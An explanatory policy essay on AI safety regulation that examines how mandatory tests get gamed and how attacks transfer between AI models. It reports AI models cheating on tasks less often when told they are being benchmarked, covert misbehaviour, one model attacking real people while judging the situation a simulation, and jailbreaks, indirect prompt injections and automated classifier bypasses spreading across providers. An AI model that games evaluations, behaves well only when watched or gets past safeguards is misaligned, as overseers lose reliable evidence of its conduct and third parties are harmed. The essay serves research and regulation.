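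Different safeguards at the leading companies would therefore help most against attackers whose tasks only the leading models can perform. They would do little against phishing emails, or against the use of software vulnerabilities like those in the Claude Fable 5 case, which less capable models could also find. Once a downloadable model can perform a task that previously required a leading one, an attacker no longer needs a jailbreak for it, and the leading companies' classifiers won't prevent it, whether they are shared or different.

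## What happens when the required control is a test

Someone who wants to misuse AI can try another provider if one refuses, but a company that must pass a test before selling its product can't avoid the test without giving up the market. To pass, it can make the product safer, or it can find out what the test measures and improve only that, which is often cheaper.

Suppose a regulator allows the release of an AI model only if the model refuses 95% of the 500 harmful requests on a fixed list. A company whose model refuses 85% could pass by building better safeguards for $10 million, or by training the model on requests much like those on the list for $500,000. Either way, it gets permission to release the model. Before the rule, the company had little reason to spend even the $500,000. This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once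 it becomes a target.

### Volkswagen's software

Laboratories measure a car's emissions by putting it on rollers and driving it through a published sequence of speeds. Every car goes through the same sequence, so the results are comparable. But a carmaker can program a car to recognise the sequence.

Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test. The software monitored the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. When these readings matched the test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. Otherwise it turned them down, and the US Environmental Protection Agency found that emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, then rose to between 10 and 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen avoided the drawbacks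 of running the controls all the time, such as extra wear on parts. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software, so the cost of writing it was very low per car.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hired them to measure the road emissions of diesel cars sold in the United States. They fitted three cars with portable analysers and drove them in California, taking one, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back. The Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Jetta 15 to 35 times, while a BMW X5 mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers in California's own laboratory.

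The researchers published these results in May 2014, but they didn't know the cause. Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update that it said would solve the problem, but California's regulators found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted what it had done only in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its models for the next year. The road test revealed the high emissions because Volkswagen hadn't designed its cars to pass it, but regulators then needed more than a year to prove a violation.

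### Gaming without fraud

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States, but carmakers that broke no law also built cars that polluted much less in the laboratory than on the road. In 2016 the British government published tests of 37 diesel models and found no sign that any other company had used software like Volkswagen's. But the cars approved under Euro 6, then Europe's newest standard, emitted an average of about 500 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, compared with a laboratory limit of 80. Some cars reduced their emissions controls when the air was colder than in the laboratory. Their makers said this protected the engine.

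These cars had different engines and emissions controls, but they all exceeded the limit because their makers had designed them for the same test.

The EU responded by adding a road test with portable analysers, which applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars two years later. Traffic, hills and weather vary from one drive to the next, so software can't simply look for a known sequence of speeds. The laboratory limit stayed at 80 milligrams, and regulators at first allowed up to 168 on the road. The German motoring club ADAC later found that, even with this looser limit, diesel cars approved under the road test emitted about three quarters less nitrogen oxide on average than earlier Euro 6 cars. The new test probably caused much of the drop, but the scandal and cities' restrictions on older diesels also gave carmakers reasons to cut emissions.

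Carmakers gamed fuel consumption tests over a longer period. The EU sets each carmaker a target for its new cars' average carbon dioxide emissions, which depend directly on fuel consumption, and some countries tax cars according to the official figures. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001 and 42% more in 2015. Carmakers could lower the official figure without illegal software, for instance by testing a car without heavy optional equipment or with the battery fully charged. Fast driving and air conditioning also raise consumption on the road, but drivers' habits are unlikely to have changed enough to explain such a large increase in the gap.

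In *Who benefits when firms game corrective policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) found "startling increases" in gaming of these carbon ratings. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, they calculate that a policy meant to reduce emissions roughly triples what a single company gains from gaming when all other companies are honest. This supports the view that requiring a test increases the gain from defeating it, although the estimate comes from a simulation of the car market.

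More surprisingly, car buyers in the simulation gain from gaming on balance, even when it fools them. They make some bad choices because they trust the official figures, but gaming also makes it cheaper for carmakers to comply, and competition leads carmakers to pass on some of the savings as lower prices. Reynaert and Sallee found that, under a strict policy, the benefit from lower prices was about ten times the harm from bad choices. This calculation covers only buyers, and other people bear most of the damage from the extra emissions.

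AI customers may be in the same position as car buyers. If a provider tunes its model to a required safety test instead of strengthening its safeguards, customers may get a cheaper model that refuses fewer of their requests. They would have little reason to complain, so a regulator can't rely on them to report the problem.

### Should the examiner publish its model?

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It uses its own models to estimate how much each bank with at least $100 billion in assets would lose in a hypothetical recession. The more a bank would lose, the more capital it has to hold. Capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Banks usually want to hold less of it so they can pay out more to shareholders or support more lending.

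For years the Federal Reserve described its stress-test models in general terms but kept important details secret, partly to keep banks from gaming the tests. Suppose the model predicts that banks would lose 4% on office loans and 6% on hotel loans, when the true figure for both is 6%. A bank that knew this could replace hotel loans with office loans and hold less capital without becoming safer. If every bank did so, a collapse in office rents would hurt all of them at once.

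The Federal Reserve also warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks would copy its models instead of building their own and all overlook the same risks. Banks could do this without trying to cheat, because a bank with a copy of the official model can predict its capital requirement, while a different model might only lead to arguments with its supervisors. An AI company might similarly copy the government's safety test for its internal checks and stop looking for dangers specific to its own model.

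Banks objected that they couldn't properly challenge a legal requirement set by secret models. If a faulty equation forced a bank to hold another $1 billion, the bank couldn't see the error. Hintze (2026) traces the Federal Reserve's change of policy to a 2024 lawsuit alleging that its opaque models produced volatile results. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, the published documents would include the equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them. The Federal Reserve (2025) also proposed making regular disclosure part of its rules and asked for comments on the scenarios for the 2026 test.

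Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects disclosure to make the stress tests fairer and more effective. According to a summary by the financial news service AllMind, Michael Barr, another member of the Fed's board, opposed the plan because he thought it would weaken the tests, make them less credible and perhaps encourage banks to hold less capital. Both could be right, because disclosure would let banks find errors that make their capital requirements too high, but they would have no reason to report errors that make those requirements too low.

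In February 2026 the Federal Reserve postponed the most important effect of the change by keeping banks' existing capital requirements through 2027. It may then calculate new ones with models that take account of public comments, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains that the 2026 test would follow the approach published in June 2025 while the public commented on the proposed models. Banks have therefore had little time or reason to rearrange their loans around the published models, and nobody can yet say whether the predicted monoculture will appear.

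### Choosing the best of many attempts

A company can also get a better score by taking the test many times and reporting only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this on Chatbot Arena, a popular website that ranks AI models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The website uses these votes to score each model, and a win over a strong opponent raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one.

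The score is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors happen to vote and what they ask. If a company tests N versions of a model privately, with scores S₁, S₂, … Sₙ, and publishes only the best, then on average

E[max(S₁, S₂, … Sₙ)] > E[S₁]

even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues checked this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which were candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

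Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average by luck alone. Real versions also differ in quality, so a company that tests many gains more. The paper is inconsistent about how much more. It estimates about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 from ten in another.

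Companies could also train their models on data from the test itself. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the website. The researchers trained a small model on different mixtures of data and compared its answers with another model's on ArenaHard, a separate test that closely tracks the website's rankings. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons when trained without the website's data and 49.9% when that data made up 70% of the mixture. It improved little on other tasks, so the training mostly made it better at what the website's visitors reward.

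Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena, which operates the website, disputed their account in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as it liked, subject to capacity, and that it published scores only for models available to the public. The programmer and blogger Willison pointed out that this doesn't answer the main criticism. A company can still submit dozens of versions, release the one with the highest score and leave the others unpublished.

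By April 2026, the operator, now called Arena, required companies to confirm in writing that the model they release is identical to the one they tested. This prevents a company from earning a score with one model and selling another, but it wouldn't by itself stop a company from testing 27 models and releasing the one with the luckiest score.

Chatbot Arena is a voluntary measure of popularity, but on a required safety test, repeated attempts could turn a fail into a pass. Suppose a model passes if it gives harmful answers to no more than 10% of 300 requests. A model whose true rate is 12% has about a one in six chance of passing. If the company can submit ten equally unsafe versions, each tested on newly chosen requests, the chance that at least one passes is above 80%. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and counting them all. Singh and colleagues similarly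 recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score and limit private versions to perhaps three at a time.

### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise a test, but an AI model may learn to do so without anyone intending it. Its training data includes descriptions of tests, and test situations often look artificial. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts as its developers intend, for instance by giving it an opportunity to deceive them.

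The figure shows that the model often thought it might be in a test, but not that it was sure, that it behaved differently as a result, or that it could tell tests from real use. A model that suspects a test just as often in real use can't use that suspicion to cheat.

How much more a model misbehaves in real use than in tests depends on how often it suspects a test in each. Suppose a model misbehaves half the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 2% of them. If it suspects a test in 5% of real situations, it will misbehave in 47.5% of them, but if it suspects one in 90%, it will misbehave in only 5%.

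Other measurements concern behaviour more directly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its main figure from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviewed each test conversation, and a judge then rated how far awareness of the test had affected a choice the model made. The judge found a connection to a specific choice in 43% of the conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

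Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI edited models' written reasoning to remove or add the idea that the model was being tested. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research newsletter, removing it raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. These older models would therefore have looked safer in a test they recognised.

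*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a newer experiment that found a larger effect in Claude Fable 5.2. On a programming task designed to tempt it to cheat, the model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when one added sentence said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated very little in most of the author's artificial tasks, yet it exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming benchmark. The author calls the results very tentative, and the comparison with and without the sentence covers only one task.

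The evidence is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI agents' decisions in tests and in real use when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling them that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was meant to measure substantially improved their results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

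This result is especially relevant to a required test because a regulator would normally publish the test's purpose, and later models would probably be trained on text that describes it. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, that information would improve the models' scores, and the scores would be weaker evidence of how the models behave without it.

A model can also wrongly decide that a real situation is a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the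 attack would harm real people. They recommend counting misbehaviour in a test as evidence of a problem even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

Models from companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI are also starting to recognise safety tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. If every government relied on the same set of artificial scenarios, models from many companies might start to recognise them at about the same time, which would make all their scores misleading.

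### Making a test harder to game

A regulator can keep the test questions secret, replace them regularly, use several evaluators, or check what happens in real use. Each remedy makes it harder either to compare companies or to treat them fairly.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | Problem for comparison | Problem for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | Tuning a model to known questions | Outsiders can't repeat the test | A company can't challenge a faulty question |
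| New questions each year | Using leaked or remembered questions | Scores from different years may mean different things | One company may face a harder test than another |
| Several evaluators | Preparing for one evaluator's methods | Evaluators may disagree | The verdict may depend on who does the testing |
| Checks in real use | Behaving well only in tests | Companies have different users and uses | Companies may face penalties for conditions they can't control |

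Testers can't always keep their questions secret, because a provider that runs the model on its own computers can record the questions they send. Singh and colleagues found that companies that connected their own models to Chatbot Arena could collect every request sent to those models. A regulator could instead run the model on its own computers, but it would then need a copy of the model, one of the company's most valuable assets, and would have to protect it from theft.

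The regulator can reduce the unfairness by publishing what it will test while keeping the questions secret, just as learner drivers know which skills the examiner will check but not which roads they will take. It can also publish questions after it stops using them, so that companies can look for mistakes and appeal. But secret or new questions would not help much against a model that recognises any artificial situation, even one it has never seen.

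If the questions change every year, the regulator can keep some old ones to compare results over time. Keeping only a few limits the damage from a leak but makes the comparison imprecise. With 100 repeated questions and a failure rate of 10%, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The regulator would probably miss a rise from 10% to 13%, even though that is 30% more failures.

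Having several evaluators makes it less useful to prepare for any one of them, but the benefit depends largely on who chooses which ones a model must pass. If companies choose, as they do with auditors under the White House Accord, they may pick the most lenient. If the regulator requires a pass from all of them, safe models will fail more often. If four evaluators each wrongly fail a safe model 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, about 19% of safe models will fail at least one. Choosing an evaluator at random avoids both problems, but two equally safe models may then get different verdicts.

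Checks in real use come closest to measuring what the regulator wants to know, but they are less precise because conditions vary. For this reason, the EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged this allowance in court. They won in 2018 but lost on appeal in 2022, when the test was already in use.

For AI, such checks would mean examining a sample of real conversations and tasks, which reduces users' privacy and finds problems only after release. Serious misuse is rare, so a small sample may contain none. Monitors may also find less in future. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

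Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings. They could then look for signs that a model recognises a test even when its output doesn't mention one, and alter its internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes. This would address the problem before release, but companies would have to trust more outsiders with their models, and a regulator would need to explain to them why evidence from inside a model justifies keeping it off the market.

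A check in real use can be small if the difference between test results and real behavior is large. West Virginia University needed only three cars because the two Volkswagens among them emitted many times the limit. If a model misbehaved in 2% of tests but in nearly half of comparable real situations, checking 50 such situations would probably reveal the difference. A regulator could therefore use one fixed test to compare companies and spot checks in real use to find out whether the test still predicts real behavior.

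## How far one attack carries across AI models

Using different safeguards protects providers only if an attacker who defeats one has to start over on the next. The earlier example, in which each of ten separate controls cost $100,000 to break, relied on this assumption. In practice, attackers can often reuse some of their work. Researchers say an attack "transfers" if it works on a system other than the one it was developed for.

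An attacker can reuse an exact input by giving the same text or image to another model. An attacker can also reuse a technique by keeping the general idea and rewriting the input for each model. Or the attacker can reuse a procedure, a program or routine that generates attacks, by running it again on each model, which may produce a different input each time.

Let D be what the attacker spends once and R what each system costs after that. Breaking n systems then costs

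D + nR

If ten controls each cost $100,000 to break and have nothing in common, breaking all ten costs $1 million. If one input works on all ten, adapting it to each control costs almost nothing, and the total is about $100,000. If the attacker spends $90,000 developing a technique and $10,000 adapting it to each control, the total is $190,000. In that case, using ten different controls instead of one shared control adds $90,000 to the attacker's costs, compared with $900,000 if the controls had nothing in common.

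### Strong attacks and similar models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict when an input that jailbreaks one model will also work, unchanged, on another. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from each of 20 open-weight models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a fully helpful answer).

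The researchers defined an input's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and its success as the highest. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, the input's strength is 0.09 and its success is 0.9. A strong input works nearly every time, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one high-scoring answer.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the prompt. For every prompt, the researchers found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations in each model. The similarity of two models is the number of these neighbours they share, divided by the number that appear in either model's set. If the models share 50 of the 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

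The study measured transfer by how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another, which is different from how often attacks succeeded on the second model. Transfer was stronger between models that represented text more similarly, and the study found no highly similar pair with weak transfer. However, some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so a regulator couldn't conclude that two models have different weaknesses just because they represent text differently.

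Similarity also seems to cause transfer. When Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions, the two became more similar. In one case their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning they agreed on about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. Jailbreaks developed on the imitating model then worked better on the model it imitated, although the training data included none of that model's answers to harmful requests. Developers often train models on the outputs of a few leading ones for ordinary commercial reasons, and they may copy weaknesses along with abilities.

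Angell and colleagues recommend adding safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, because a company can inspect and upgrade these without changing the model. But if every provider added the same classifier, attacks on it would transfer between providers too.

### Attacks on a model's internals

Some attacks hardly transfer between models. Two research teams found that images designed to jailbreak one model that reads both pictures and text did not work on others, although text jailbreaks often transfer. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain the difference by distinguishing attacks that change the input from attacks that change a model's internal representation of it. They argue that an image acts on these models more like a change to the representation.

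Their proof uses two simple models that give the same answer to every input but represent it differently. Suppose that one model computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the representation of the input x, and w contains the weights that turn it into an answer. The other model uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, so that Q cancels out and the answers are identical. If an attacker changes the input, both models therefore make the same mistake. If the attacker instead adds a change d to the representation, the answer moves by w · d in one model and by w · (Qd) in the other.

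If Q is a random rotation, the change is equally likely to push the other model's answer toward or away from what the attacker wants. For an attack that does the most damage to the original model, the average size of the effect on the other model is about √(2/(πH)) times the original effect, where H is the number of values in the representation. With 4,096 values, that is a little over 1%.

Experiments with real models gave similar results. Attacks on the internal representations of language models mostly failed on other models, except where the representations were closely aligned. Text attacks developed on two models that read pictures and text had success rates from 0% to 100% on 14 others.

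These results fit Angell and colleagues' finding that similar representations make transfer more likely. The results offer little reassurance about commercial chatbots, whose users can only send inputs. Someone who can change a model's internals already has a copy of it, so they don't need to get past a provider's classifier.

### Attacks on AI agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition that tested whether attacks that work on one leading commercial model also work on others. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to do something harmful without telling the user, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

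Transfer matters more to an attacker who plants an instruction on a web page than to a misuser who can choose a model, because the attacker often doesn't know which model will read the page. Suppose ten models are equally popular. An attack that works half the time on one model and never on the other nine will succeed on 5% of the agents that read the page. An attack that works half the time on all ten will succeed on 50%, making the attacker's expected gain ten times as large.

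The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken the open-weight model Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. An attacker who can break the best-protected model can therefore often break the rest, but attacks that break only a weak model mostly work on other weak models.

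Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen but on none of the closed models, which only their developers can run. These attacks show that transfer can fail completely. But they were selected, presumably because publishing them would do little harm, so they don't show how often attacks on Qwen transfer.

The researchers also looked for near-identical attacks that worked in different settings. One template, with small changes of wording, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A single participant wrote all 63 successful versions. A word-for-word copy of one version might have failed elsewhere, so tests of exact inputs can underestimate how widely a technique works.

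Other features of the competition may make transfer look more common than it is. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it to others, and some attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. The models are also old. The organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model from the company Reflection. In the original reruns, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Replacing a model can therefore make many old attacks useless, though the new model may have weaknesses of its own.

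Newer models gave very different results in a test of payment agents. For *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected attacks that people had written for prize money to try to make an AI agent pay someone it was not allowed to pay. Uchibeke replayed 2,809 of them on 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Only 73 (2.6%) defeated any model, and only one defeated as many as five.

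Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded on at least one model, while Uchibeke replayed both successful and failed attempts. Uchibeke's rate is low partly because many of the attacks were poor. But even the 73 that worked on at least one model rarely worked on many, which suggests that using different models gives some protection against copied inputs. Uchibeke's company makes the authorization software that the study evaluates, so it has an interest in showing that the software adds protection, but no obvious interest in finding that attacks transfer poorly.

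### What counts as success

Transfer looks more common if researchers count every answer that isn't a refusal. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. The attacks produced harmful answers 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were developed for, but 1.4% to 7.9% on the others. The same attacks avoided a refusal about half the time on Gemma 1 and 14% to 18% of the time on Gemma 4. An earlier version of the paper reported these higher figures as the rate of transfer.

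A model that doesn't refuse a request may have misunderstood it or given an answer too vague to help anyone. Uchibeke's results could be misread in a similar way. In one set of 1,293 prompts, 63% got all 14 models to request a payment, but all of those payments went to approved recipients. Counting payments alone would have suggested that every model shared a weakness, although the models had done what their instructions allowed.

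Most of these studies attack the models themselves, but a rule might require a separate classifier. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tests whether an attack on one image safety classifier works on others. The researchers altered harmless images so that a classifier would block them, a method a company could use to disrupt a competitor's service. The attack succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the classifier it was designed for, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on others, probably because the classifiers process images differently.

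The same altered images could cause false refusals at every provider if they all used the same one of these classifiers, but the damage would mostly stay with one provider if they used different ones. This is the most direct evidence that using different classifiers can limit an attack, though it concerns false refusals rather than harmful requests that get through. The researchers also weren't trying to make the attack transfer. In their scenario, the attacker would prefer that it not transfer, because the attacker's own service also has a classifier.

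### How much difference retraining makes

If differences between models limit transfer, providers might create them cheaply by retraining. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much difference retraining makes. They used 75 small models, three pretrained on each of 25 collections of training data. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The three runs on each collection differed only in their random seed, which set the model's starting numbers and the order of the data. The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models.

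One study recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, then calculated the correlation between the results for each pair of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the prompts' success rates on the two models rose and fell together perfectly. Two models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models pretrained on different data.

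A provider that only reshuffles its safety training gets a model with almost exactly the same weaknesses. A new pretraining run changes them more. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in safety training.

But the attacker doesn't need the best template. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model pretrained separately on the same data, and 92% as often on one pretrained separately on different data. A new pretraining run would provide little protection against someone who tries several hundred prompts. The models had the same basic design and safety training, which may explain why their weaknesses stayed so similar. Chang and colleagues counted answers that weren't refusals, the same measure that made transfer look so common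 in the Gemma study. Their main results come from models with only a billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

The study also suggests a way to find out whether two products rely on the same model. With 50 prompts, the researchers could identify 98% of the time which of the 75 pretraining runs a model came from. A regulator might use a similar test to discover that several providers are offering versions of one model. An attacker might use it to learn where else a jailbreak would work.

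### How many attacks it takes to break them all

Transfer rates describe what one attack does to other models, but not how many attacks someone would need to break most of the market. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' group measure, which they call systemic adversarial robustness, answers that question. For a pool of M models and a chosen share s,

SAR(s) = k(s) / M

where k(s) is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break at least a share s of the models. A low value means that a few attacks are enough because the models have weaknesses in common.

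Suppose there are two pools of five models, and each model has exactly one known attack that breaks it. In the first pool, one attack breaks three models, and two other attacks break one model each. In the second pool, five different attacks break one model each.

| Share of models to break | SAR if three models share a weakness | SAR if all weaknesses differ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1/5 = 0.2 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
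| 80% | 2/5 = 0.4 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 100% | 3/5 = 0.6 | 5/5 = 1.0 |

Breaking every model takes three attacks in one pool and five in the other, but a tester who examined each model separately would find one successful attack on each model in both pools and rate the pools equally safe.

Besides the ten small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested a pool of eight models from five developers and a pool of six models, five of them Qwen models. They trained both pools on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus. For each harmful request, they estimated how many distinct attacks it took to break all or half of the models. The table gives the averages.

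| Models to break | Original pool | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude Opus outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Four of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| All six | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Three of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

If every attack cost the same to develop, breaking all eight models would cost 29% less after both rounds of training, and breaking all six would cost 47% less. Even before the extra training, the pools were not very diverse, and one or two attacks were usually enough to break half the models.

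It is less clear how much of the drop comes from weaknesses that the models picked up from the same source. Extra training can also make each model easier to break on its own, which makes an attack more likely to break several at once. The original models in the pool of six had no safety training, so their results provide little evidence about how well safeguards survive. The researchers' search may also have missed attacks that would have broken more models, in which case the true numbers are lower.

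All the models were open and, as with the ten small ones, the attackers in the main experiments could see inside them. The figures show that common training can reduce diversity, but they don't give a regulator the number of jailbreaks needed to break the leading commercial models.

### Counting providers

Studies of ordinary mistakes suggest that a market with ten AI providers is not ten times as diverse as one with a single provider. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and found that pairs gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. They warn that the number of providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is, because models from different companies don't necessarily behave independently.

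They also looked for a better measure than the number of providers. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor, which can store two texts in less space together than separately if they share patterns. After correcting for how often each model used particular characters, the researchers found that pairs whose patterns differed more made fewer of the same mistakes on the benchmarks. Their score for shared mistakes fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, which is still above the zero that chance would produce. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing.

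The loss of diversity can be large. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.52. If n models have an average correlation of ρ, their answers contain as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the five models, this comes to about 1.6. Ten models with the same correlation would be worth about 1.8, and no number of them would be worth two. The correlation may be higher or lower for other tasks, but adding more providers helps little while it stays near one half.

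Models also make similar mistakes when they write software. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Majority voting improved results less than half as much as it would have if the errors were independent, and no group of models did better than the best single model. Programs from different models still failed together less often than programs from the same model.

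*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that coming from different vendors is weak evidence that two models will fail independently, because vendors train on much of the same public text, build on common base models and use the same tests. It recommends measuring how often models fail together, and measuring again whenever one changes.

These studies concern accidental errors, whereas attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Two models could make many of the same mistakes in mathematics but resist different jailbreaks, or the reverse. The results are most relevant where a company protects one model with several safeguards and expects each to catch what the others miss.

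### Reusing the procedure

Even if neither the input nor the technique transfers, an attacker may be able to run the same procedure on each system. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that one automated procedure, run separately against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, got past both, at a cost of about $330 for Anthropic's and $210 for OpenAI's. The attacks followed months of research and used accounts exempt from bans.

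An attack procedure doesn't necessarily work on every model. FAR.AI's search for the *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models, nor for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The strength of the safeguards probably explains this better than the differences between them. If all four companies tested had used different but weak safeguards, the same search might have broken all of them.

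When a procedure does work on several controls, developers add little to the attacker's costs by using different ones. Suppose the research costs $100,000 and each run costs $300. Breaking one shared classifier then costs $100,300, and breaking ten different classifiers costs $103,000, less than 3% more. In the earlier example, where an attacker expected to gain $5 per target, each further classifier would be worth attacking if it protected more than 60 targets.

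Using different classifiers is worth more if providers also make it expensive to practise on them. On ordinary accounts, a provider could ban the attacker after repeated blocked requests, and the attacker would have to find new accounts or work more slowly. If this raised the cost of a run to $30,000, breaking ten different classifiers would cost $400,000, about three times the $130,000 cost of breaking one shared classifier.

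## Whether layered safeguards fail independently

The earlier calculation, in which layering ten mediocre techniques left a risk of one in ten billion, assumed that the techniques fail independently. Engineers began testing that assumption on ordinary software in the 1980s.

### Programs that fail together

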